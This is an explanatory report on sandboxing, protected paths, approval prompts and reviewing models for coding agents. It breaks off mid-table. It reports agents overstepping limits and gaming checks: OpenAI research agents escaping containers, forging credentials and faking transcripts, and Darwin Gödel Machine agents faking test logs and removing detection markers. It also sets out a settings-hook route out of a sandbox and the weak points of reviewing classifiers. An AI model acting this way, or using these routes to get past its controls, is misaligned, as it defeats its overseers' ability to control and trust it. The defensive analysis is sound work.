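Many programmers run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents said they currently used a sandbox, and 35 had never used one. Among those not using one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. Most respondents were engineers and a third worked in security, so use among the general public may well be lower. However, some Codex users might have a sandbox without knowing it.

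People who had tried sandboxes complained most about networking, sharing files, and having to set up their tools again. To deal with these complaints, Prasakis designed SideKernel, a sandbox that runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine on a Mac. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a more established product, each passed 19 of 23 tests of useful features. Three similar tools passed 12. Prasakis also wrote the tests, which measure convenience, not resistance to attack.

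### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic lists several things that run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.
- Hooks have the user's full access.
- MCP servers on the user's computer also have full access.

This can easily mislead someone setting up the sandbox in a hurry. Suppose the bookshop's owner adds a sandbox rule that blocks reading the file with the database password. Shell commands can no longer open the file, but the agent's own file-reading tool still can unless the owner also adds a permission rule. If the shop runs an MCP server to search its customer records, the sandbox doesn't restrict that server. Bolin noted that Codex's sandbox doesn't restrict MCP servers either.

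To cover everything, the owner could run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic also separately publishes its sandbox software, which can sandbox the entire program.

A sandbox also can't control what happens to a file after the agent writes it. Zed gives the example of a Makefile, a file of build instructions that programmers keep with their code. An agent can add a harmful command to it without breaking any sandbox rule. If the programmer later runs `make` in a normal terminal, that command runs with the programmer's full rights. Some editors run code from the project automatically to check it for errors. Claude Code and Codex block writes to certain sensitive files within the workspace, but they can't block writes to every file that someone might later run, because writing such files is the agent's job.

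### Three products, three kinds of isolation

Anthropic uses different isolation for each of its main products, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session. Claude can't reach the user's computer from there, so the main risk is to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers. Other cloud services face much the same problem, and Anthropic spent most of its effort before launch on ordinary security work such as network configuration.

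Claude Code has to work on the programmer's real files, so a remote container would make it much less useful. Anthropic chose a process sandbox, which starts quickly, and Claude Code asks the user about exceptions. This assumes that the user can read a shell command and judge whether it's safe, which most programmers can do if they are paying attention.

Cowork does general office work on the user's own computer, and its users often can't read shell commands. Asking them to approve `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders, would achieve very little. Cowork therefore runs commands in a full virtual machine, where they can access only the folders the user has shared. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

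The no-deletion setting matters because the virtual machine doesn't protect a folder that the user has shared with full access. The Cowork user who lost 110 legal documents had presumably shared the folder they were in.

By this reasoning, the bookshop's owner has the wrong kind of product for at least half the job. An owner who writes the shop's software may be able to judge a command that changes the checkout page. But a shop assistant with no programming experience who takes over the questions about late orders needs limits that don't depend on approving commands.

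Anthropic says the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across all three products. The part that failed was a network filter the company wrote itself. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that the choice between gVisor and a virtual machine may matter less than the custom software around either one.

### When the sandbox gets in the way

Some ordinary tools don't work properly in a sandbox. Anthropic says that Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and that Jest, a popular testing tool, can hang unless the user turns off its file watcher. On macOS, tools written in Go may be unable to verify secure connections. Git can fail when it needs to replace a file that the sandbox protects.

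The bookshop's first question about late orders would fail because the database program ignores the network settings that Claude Code gives it. It can't connect even if the owner has put the database's address on the list of allowed sites. Anthropic's solution is to run that command outside the sandbox, where it has the owner's full access. If the command is a script in the shop's folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it unsandboxed. Anthropic therefore recommends a rule that requires the user to approve each run, and advises users to review the script when the prompt appears.

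When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code's model looks at the error and may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. The user or a second model normally has to approve this, but the command runs without approval in the mode that skips permission prompts, or if a rule always allows that command. Users can turn off these retries with a setting.

If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Zed may do the same and add a warning to the command's output. This can happen even on a normally configured computer, because Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, restricts the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Ubuntu's restriction protects the kernel from attackers, who had used these namespaces to exploit it, but it also makes bubblewrap harder to set up. Organisations can configure Claude Code not to start when its sandbox isn't available.

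Running one sandbox inside another can fail too. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work in a Docker container, because the container can block the kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox. But code in a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted code.

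Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't do anything. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only the commands inside, so the agent can now help the user fix a virtual machine that won't start.

Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. Many firms install software on employees' computers that watches for suspicious programs and file changes. That software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect the commands inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

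## Keeping an agent from changing its own program and settings

A sandbox limits a command only while it runs, but the files the command writes stay on disk. If the harness later loads one of those files as settings, the agent can gain wider permissions than the sandbox gave it.

Suppose the bookshop's agent runs in a sandbox that lets it write anywhere in the shop's folder, including to Claude Code's project settings. It could get out of the sandbox like this:

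1. A sandboxed command adds a hook to the settings file. The file is in the workspace, so the kernel allows the write.
2. The harness reloads its settings, which usually doesn't require a restart.
3. Just before the next tool call, the harness runs the hook's shell command outside the sandbox, with the owner's full access.

The command in step 1 never breaks a sandbox rule. Adding a new MCP server to the settings could also let the agent run code outside the sandbox, because Claude Code starts local servers there. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why its sandbox blocks writes to these files.

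An agent can change its own program or settings without an attacker being involved. An overeager agent might loosen a setting just because a permission error is blocking its task. In Lim and Neo's audits, models tried to get around a read-only file about nine times out of ten.

### Three layers of write permission

Codex and Claude Code both prevent this with three layers of rules, applied in order:

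1. The whole disk is read-only. This covers the harness program, the system's files and the settings in the user's home folder.
2. The workspace and a temporary folder become writable again.
3. Certain protected paths inside the workspace become read-only again.

The order matters. If the sandbox closed the protected paths before it opened the workspace, opening the workspace would reopen them.

The layers also have different defaults, so a file that nobody thought about stays read-only outside the workspace but writable inside it. The safety of the workspace therefore depends on how complete the list of protected files is, and the two products have quite different lists. The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists to the bookshop's folder.

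| Path in the shop's folder | Contents | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `checkout.py`, `tests` | The shop's software and its tests | Writable | Writable |
| `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` | Scripts and settings for the version-control program Git | Read-only | Read-only |
| The rest of `.git` | The project's saved history | Read-only | Writable |
| `.codex`, `.agents` | Files that Codex uses | Read-only | Not on the list |
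| `.claude` settings, hooks, skills and commands | Files that Claude Code uses | Not on the list | Read-only |
| `.mcp.json`, `.vscode`, `.idea` | MCP servers and editor settings | Not on the list | Read-only |
| `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | Standing instructions | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Codex blocks writes to all of `.git`, so a bad command in its sandbox can't erase the project's history. But saving a new version with `git commit` also writes to `.git`, so it has to happen outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes only to the parts of `.git` that can cause programs to run. Commits therefore work in its sandbox, but a bad command can also delete the history.

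Neither list includes the other product's settings, which is a problem for anyone who uses both. A command in Codex's sandbox could add a hook to `.claude/settings.json`, and Claude Code would run it the next time the owner worked in that folder. The owner can prevent the reverse, a Claude Code command changing Codex's settings, by adding `.codex` to Claude Code's own list of blocked paths.

Programmers often ask agents to update `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, so leaving these files writable is convenient. But Anthropic lists `CLAUDE.md` among the places where a prompt injection could persist after the session ends.

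Claude Code's list of protected paths extends beyond the project to most of the `.claude` folder in the user's home folder and to settings files in the folders above the workspace. If a user adds a rule that allows writes to a protected path, the sandbox still blocks them. The only way to allow them is to turn off the sandbox's file limits altogether.

Claude Code's file-editing tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover, has a separate list of protected paths in the permission system.

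### Symlinks, missing files and Git hooks

A list of names isn't enough on its own, because a program can reach a file by more than one name.

A symlink is a file that points to another location. Suppose the shop's folder contains a symlink named `images` that points to the owner's home folder. A write to `images/.bashrc` changes the home folder's `.bashrc`, a list of commands that the shell runs when it starts. A harness that only checks whether the path begins with the shop's folder would allow this write. Anthropic says software must resolve symlinks before it checks a path. In a process sandbox, the kernel checks the final location, so the danger is mostly in tools that run outside the sandbox and check paths themselves.

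Some programmers keep their settings files in a different folder and put a symlink in the usual place. Protecting only the symlink would leave the real file open to changes. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the real file. If the symlink appears during a session, the block on the real file starts with the next command.

Missing files need protection too, because if the shop has no `.claude/settings.json`, an agent could create one. On Linux, Claude Code prevents this by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at that path while a sandboxed command runs, and removing it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind. Later sessions treat it as protected, and the user's own choices, such as "don't ask again", no longer save. OpenAI describes `.codex` as read-only when it exists as a directory, so a cautious user would create the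 folder in advance, even if it is empty.

Git hooks, which are separate from Claude Code's hooks, are scripts that Git runs at fixed points, such as just before it saves a new version. Both products block agents from adding Git hooks, which would otherwise run with the owner's full rights the next time the owner committed a change from an ordinary terminal.

Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from creating items named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the workspace. If a folder contains these items, Git can treat the folder itself as a repository and read settings from it, and those settings can name programs to run. On Linux, the sandbox deletes any of these items that appear while a command is running.

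None of these tricks is new. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) lists symlink races and Git hooks among the classic software problems that agents speed up but did not create. Operating systems already have ways to deal with most of these problems.

### Which settings take precedence

Protected paths stop the agent from writing to a settings file, but they don't help if the file was already harmful when it arrived. For example, the bookshop's owner might download a free shop template that includes a `.claude` folder with settings written by a stranger.

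Claude Code combines settings from several sources: the organisation, the user, the command line and the project. The safest way to combine them is to let any source add a restriction but let only sources outside the project remove one. Claude Code does this for some settings:

- Any source can block access to a file that contains passwords, and no other source can undo the block.
- A project can't turn off the sandbox's file limits. Only the user, the command line or the organisation can.
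- If the user forbids commands from running outside the sandbox after they fail inside it, a project can't allow it again. Until version 2.1.285, it could.

By default, a project can list commands to run outside the sandbox, although those commands still go through the usual permission checks. Claude Code ignores these lists only when the sandbox is "admin-required". An organisation can make it so by forbidding unsandboxed retries in its central settings, and a user can do the same on the command line. The same setting in the user's own settings file doesn't have this effect.

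### Settings that took effect too early

Precedence rules do not help if the harness acts on a project's settings before the user has agreed to open the project. When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had answered.

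In the simplest case, an attacker puts a settings file containing a hook in a code repository. A programmer downloads the repository to review a proposed change and starts Claude Code in it. Claude Code used to read the project's settings during start-up, so it ran the attacker's hook before it displayed the prompt asking whether the programmer trusted the folder.

Rashidi confirmed two flaws of this kind in the US National Vulnerability Database:

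- CVE-2025-59536 let a project run its own code before the user accepted the trust prompt. It has a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and affected versions before 1.0.111.
- CVE-2026-21852 let a malicious project send out data before the user accepted, including the user's Anthropic API keys, which give access to a paid account. It has a severity of 7.5, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads and runs a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the computer. The fix does not protect a user who accepts without looking at what the project contains.

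Other coding tools have had serious flaws. Rashidi lists CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 that let an attacker inject commands. It has a severity score of 7.8, and Microsoft fixed it in version 17.14.12.

The Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents in 2026. Contestants had to attack through ordinary use, such as having the agent open a web page or a repository, and they couldn't rely on modes that skip permission checks. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, though the companies already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

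### Where the harness runs

The harness can run inside the sandbox with the agent's commands or outside it. Anthropic has tried both with Cowork.

In Cowork's first design, the agent's main loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside was authorized to exempt a command from that isolation. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where the harness runs outside the sandbox and can sandbox or exempt each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can therefore lead Claude Code to run a command unsandboxed.

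But a harness inside the sandbox runs in the same virtual machine as the commands it supervises. A command that gained administrator rights there could probably alter the harness, along with any limits that the machine's kernel enforces. Anthropic planned for this in Cowork, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms work from outside that kernel and would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine to cope with start-up failures. It says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code the agent runs can reach.

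It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and could break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow.

Running the harness outside the sandbox seems better for protecting the agent's own code, because sandboxed commands can't overwrite a harness they can't reach. But it also makes the harness a more valuable target, since the harness then has the user's rights. Any rule that lets it make exceptions therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the sandbox itself.

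### Did the AI Scientist rewrite its own code?

One of the best-known examples of an agent changing its own program is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system in which a language model designs experiments, writes the code for them and drafts papers about the results. Sakana reported that the system had modified its own code. In one case, an experiment ran past its 7,200-second limit, and the model proposed raising the limit. In another, the model edited a script so that the script would relaunch itself.

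Critics compared Sakana's screenshots with the software it released and argue that the model did not change the harness's time limit. The file it changed was `experiment.py`, which it had been instructed to edit. A separate file, `perform_experiments.py`, ran the experiments, and in the released version the model couldn't modify it. The time check in the screenshot looks like the timing code in the experiment file, not the harness's time limit. The released prompts did not include an instruction to leave the time limit alone.

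The critics also explain the relaunching as an ordinary misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt said that "we will run" a certain command after each change, meaning that the harness would run it, but the model seems to have taken this as a request to put the command in the file.

The critics' account fits the code better, but it isn't certain. The screenshots match none of the released logs, and the released experiment files contain no such time limit, so the episode probably involved an earlier version. If the critics are right, the AI Scientist changed part of an experiment, as it had been asked to, and left its harness unchanged.

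Under either account, the agent can override a time limit set in a file it may edit. The released version keeps its limit in the harness.

### OpenAI's research computers in July 2026

In a much stronger case, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

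The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret answer, called a flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. They set up an unauthorised message board to share what they found, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

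The agents attacked some of OpenAI's own computers too. The sandboxes had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. In its technical report, OpenAI describes three separate attacks that involved it:

- Starting on July 9, an agent altered Artifactory's store of container images so that a request for a trusted test image could return one that the agent controlled. If the test had then started its target from that image, the agent would have controlled the program it was trying to break into. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system used the altered image.
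- On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container and take over the machine it ran on.
- The same day, in a different test run, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to forge an administrator's credentials, and they went on to gain full control of a research cluster.

The agents used their control of the cluster to obtain credentials for other OpenAI systems, including the service that stores OpenAI's secrets. They then used these credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet.

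The agents were interfering with the system that tested them, not rewriting their own harness or weights. Evaluators usually keep graders on a separate system, which protects the graders only as long as the agent can't break into that system.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found a similar motive behind the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had worked together to find a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. They also studied how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. According to OpenAI, many of the agents already had the flag, so the extra effort did nothing for their scores. The investigation didn't cover the later attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI is the only source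 for those.

These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions. This is one company's result on one test, but the harness also made a large difference in the benchmarks of overeager actions. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these research sandboxes and now runs each one in a small virtual machine.

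### Agents designed to change their own code

Some researchers want agents to rewrite their own programs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent, built in 2025 with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, that edits its own Python code. The name comes from an older idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Gödel Machine, which would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine runs tests instead:

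1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent edits its own code, for example to add a better tool for viewing files. The underlying language model stays the same.
3. The system runs the new version on a set of programming tasks and records its score.
4. The new version joins the archive, where it can become the starting point for later changes.

The system doesn't always start from the best version so far. Some versions that scored worse than their parents led to better ones later.

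The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-editing or without the archive did worse. An agent that had improved itself while using Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better with other models, which suggests it had found generally useful changes to the harness.

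The agents ran in sandboxes, with human supervision and limited web access, but still found ways to cheat. In some runs, an agent wrote a fake log that made it look as if it had run and passed its tests. The log became part of the conversation, and the agent later treated the tests as passed.

Sakana's team tried to get the system to stop faking results. They added markers to the agent's tool use so that a program could detect fakes, and they gave higher scores to versions that faked less. In many cases the system found real solutions, but in some it removed the markers, against its instructions, and one such version received a perfect score.

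The team caught this because the archive records every change. Sakana says that more work is needed to prevent such cheating. The design was weak because it relied entirely on the test in place of a mathematical proof, yet part of the test was in code that the agent could edit.

Newer agents may change themselves without a separate test after each change. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, write that leading coding agents now produce parts of their own harness code and settings, and that some can change their tools during a task. When such an agent finishes, its harness may differ from the one its developers tested.

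### How small changes add up

Even a person who checks every change can miss a gradual loss of protection, because no single change shows how much control the user has lost. Gertler and colleagues call this progressive envelope degradation, the "envelope" being the limits the harness puts on the model. In their example, an agent first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool.

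This could easily happen at the bookshop. Suppose the agent suggests these changes over a month, and the owner approves each one:

- It skips a checkout test that keeps timing out.
- It lets a reporting script run outside the sandbox, because the database program doesn't work inside.
- It stops asking for approval of the script, because the owner always says yes.

Each suggestion has a sensible reason. But the agent can edit the script, so it can now run any command with the owner's full access, and the tests no longer fully cover the checkout page. Protected paths don't prevent this, because the owner agreed to the changes.

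Gertler and colleagues propose five records to make the drift visible: what the developers released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. The record of each change should include the old and new values, who or what asked for the change, and who authorised it. Someone could then compare today's settings with those of a month ago instead of judging only the latest edit.

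An agent that can turn off an approval step could also leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log kept where the agent can't write, in a form that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. These protections aren't enough if entries are already false when they reach the log. They note that in the OpenAI incident, about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The fakes were small, and the investigators didn't establish that any agent had altered earlier entries. A reliable system would still need to compare the log with separate observations of what the computer did.

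The proposal is untested, and current products support only part of it. According to the same paper, Claude Code has logs and permission records that allow a partial reconstruction, but it keeps no dedicated record of changes to its own configuration.

### Separating a proposed change from its release

An agent can help improve its own harness without having the power to put the changes into use. Hegelich and colleagues state the principle as "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority." Software teams already have a way to do this, because they treat changes by human programmers much the same way. For a change to the bookshop agent's settings, it could go like this:

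1. The agent edits a separate copy of the settings. The harness continues to use the current version.
2. Another computer tests the copy. The tests and the program that scores them are stored where the agent can't change them.
3. The owner reads a comparison between the proposed settings and the last version that someone reviewed in full, then approves or rejects the change.
4. If the owner approves, an account that the agent can't use installs the settings as a new numbered version.
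5. If something goes wrong, the owner reinstalls the previous version.

The tests in step 2 have to be outside the agent's reach for the same reason the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers should have been. The comparison in step 3 makes gradual drift easier to notice because it would show the skipped test, the unsandboxed script and the missing approval together.

The separate account in step 4 is probably the easiest part to get wrong. If the agent runs under the owner's login, and that login can approve and install changes, the agent can too. A shop with one owner and one laptop would need at least a second account for installing changes, with a password that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read.

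Outside tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. A new version could pass every programming task and still be more likely to delete files, unless the tests include situations where a careful agent would stop and ask. The person who approves the change therefore has to notice what the tests leave out, which is hard to do well when reviewing many changes in a day.

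## Approval prompts, command filters and reviewing models

A harness can also check an action before running it. It can compare the text of a command with a list of rules, ask a second model to judge the action, or ask the user. Harnesses tend to apply the checks in that order because rules are almost instant, while people are slow and get tired.

Suppose the bookshop's owner asks Claude Code to free up some disk space. Claude Code is in auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the owner's place. Going by Anthropic's description, the checks would run like this:

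1. The agent searches the shop's folder for large files. Searching is on a built-in list of actions that can't change anything, so it runs immediately. The owner's saved permission rules also apply at this stage.
2. The agent edits a clean-up script in the shop's folder. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, because the owner can review them later with version control.
3. The agent proposes a shell command that deletes old database backups. No rule covers it, so the harness sends it to the classifier. The classifier would probably block it, because the owner never mentioned backups and the deletion is permanent.
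4. The harness tells the agent why the classifier blocked the command, and the agent looks for a safer way to free up space. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the owner.

According to OpenAI, commands that stay inside Codex's sandbox normally run without review. If a command needs to leave the sandbox, Codex asks the user for approval by default, or asks a second model if the user has turned on Auto-review. Rules can let specific commands run outside the sandbox without this approval, or block them.

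### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user about file changes, shell commands and network access. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which cut prompts by 84% in internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

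At that rate, someone who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. A user who approves 93% of prompts would have refused 7 of the 100, and would refuse about 1 of the 16 if the approval rate stayed the same. The approval rate might change, because the remaining prompts are for different kinds of action and people may read 16 prompts more carefully than 100.

Neither figure measures how much harm the checks prevent. A 93% approval rate would be fine if all the approved commands were safe, but the figure doesn't show whether they were. Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm, since a harness could cut prompts by 100% by turning them off. Some of the 84 commands that no longer cause a prompt can still do damage, because the sandbox lets them delete the shop's own software.

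Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

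Real users approve 97% of prompts, which is even higher than the earlier figure, although they are working with their own files and these testers were in a practice environment. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a shell command and comes up less often.

Some users avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said the GPT-5.6 file deletions mostly happened in Codex's equivalent mode, with Auto-review also off.

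Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work well when an agent slowly drifts off course, but it doesn't help with a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

### Why command filters fail

A denylist blocks the commands on a list and allows everything else. It often fails because different commands can have the same effect. If the bookshop's owner blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with `find` or a few lines of Python. Rashidi describes a study that found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 published denylists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

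A single command can also have many different effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on the project's Makefile. In one folder it might delete only the build files, and in another the source code and the project's entire history, but a filter receives the same text in both cases.

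An allowlist is safer because an unfamiliar command triggers a prompt instead of running. OpenAI (2026) uses narrow rules of this kind for its own staff. One allows `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, but not other `gh` commands. However, users can save approval rules that are broader than they intended, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`.

### What the reviewing model sees

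A reviewing model can take the user's request into account, which a text filter can't. For example, deleting a folder may be what the user asked for in one session and a serious mistake in another. Codex and Claude Code both offer this kind of review, but they differ in which actions they send for review and what information they give the reviewer.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
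| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions it reviews | Those that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project, unless a rule already covers them |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| After repeated blocks | Stops the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Asks the user after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
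| On by default | No | Yes, in recent versions |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also hides tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. When it included both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions.

Because tool results are hidden from the classifier, it can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up. It also can't read a script that was already in the project, although it can see any script the agent wrote itself. Anthropic has since given it some of the missing facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

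In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, by contrast, the reviewer is a separate Codex agent that sees tool results and can occasionally run its own read-only checks. This gives it more context but can also expose it to an attacker's text.

Auto-review judges both how risky an action is and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and critical ones never go ahead. If the reviewer crashes, gives an unreadable answer or takes too long, the action doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

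After the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to look for a workaround. The user can approve the exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

Auto mode has more than twenty default rules that block actions such as destroying data, turning off logs and searching for passwords. The classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. If Claude Code is running without a user to ask, repeated blocks end the session.

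Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings can't turn it on, so a downloaded template can't switch a user to automatic review.

### How much the reviewers catch

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's experience with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

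These numbers are evidence that Auto-review is convenient, but not that all 713 approvals were right. The team tested safety on artificial cases, where the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests from early 2026, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

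The full classifier therefore caught about 83% of overeager actions. The test had only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

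Newer figures vary a lot with the test:

- Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks specifically to fool the classifier. After Anthropic made improvements, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.
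- In an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

The last result is so much worse partly because many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The classifier also has the most trouble working out what the user agreed to when the request is ambiguous. The 89% figure comes from commands that were clearly dangerous, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles requests like "clean up the old files".

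Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the bookshop, that would include any command that changes the customer database.

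### Prompt injection and the user's own words

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection without a reviewer. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time. An attacker could make 100 attempts through the bookshop's delivery notes.

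In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against newer models, in a test for Anthropic. The attacks never succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time in full-access mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the comparison may be out of date.

Even with permission checks turned off, the attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. Auto-review made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, though some attacks still got through.

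A reviewer that relies on the user's intent has trouble when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

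Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. This may help against this kind of attack, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does. Anthropic concluded from the exercise that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

### Fixed rules against a small model

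In November 2026, Hegelich and colleagues compared several kinds of check on 132 attacks and 120 harmless actions. Their own fixed rules use more than the command's text, including where a file path really leads and which network address a website name points to.

| Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
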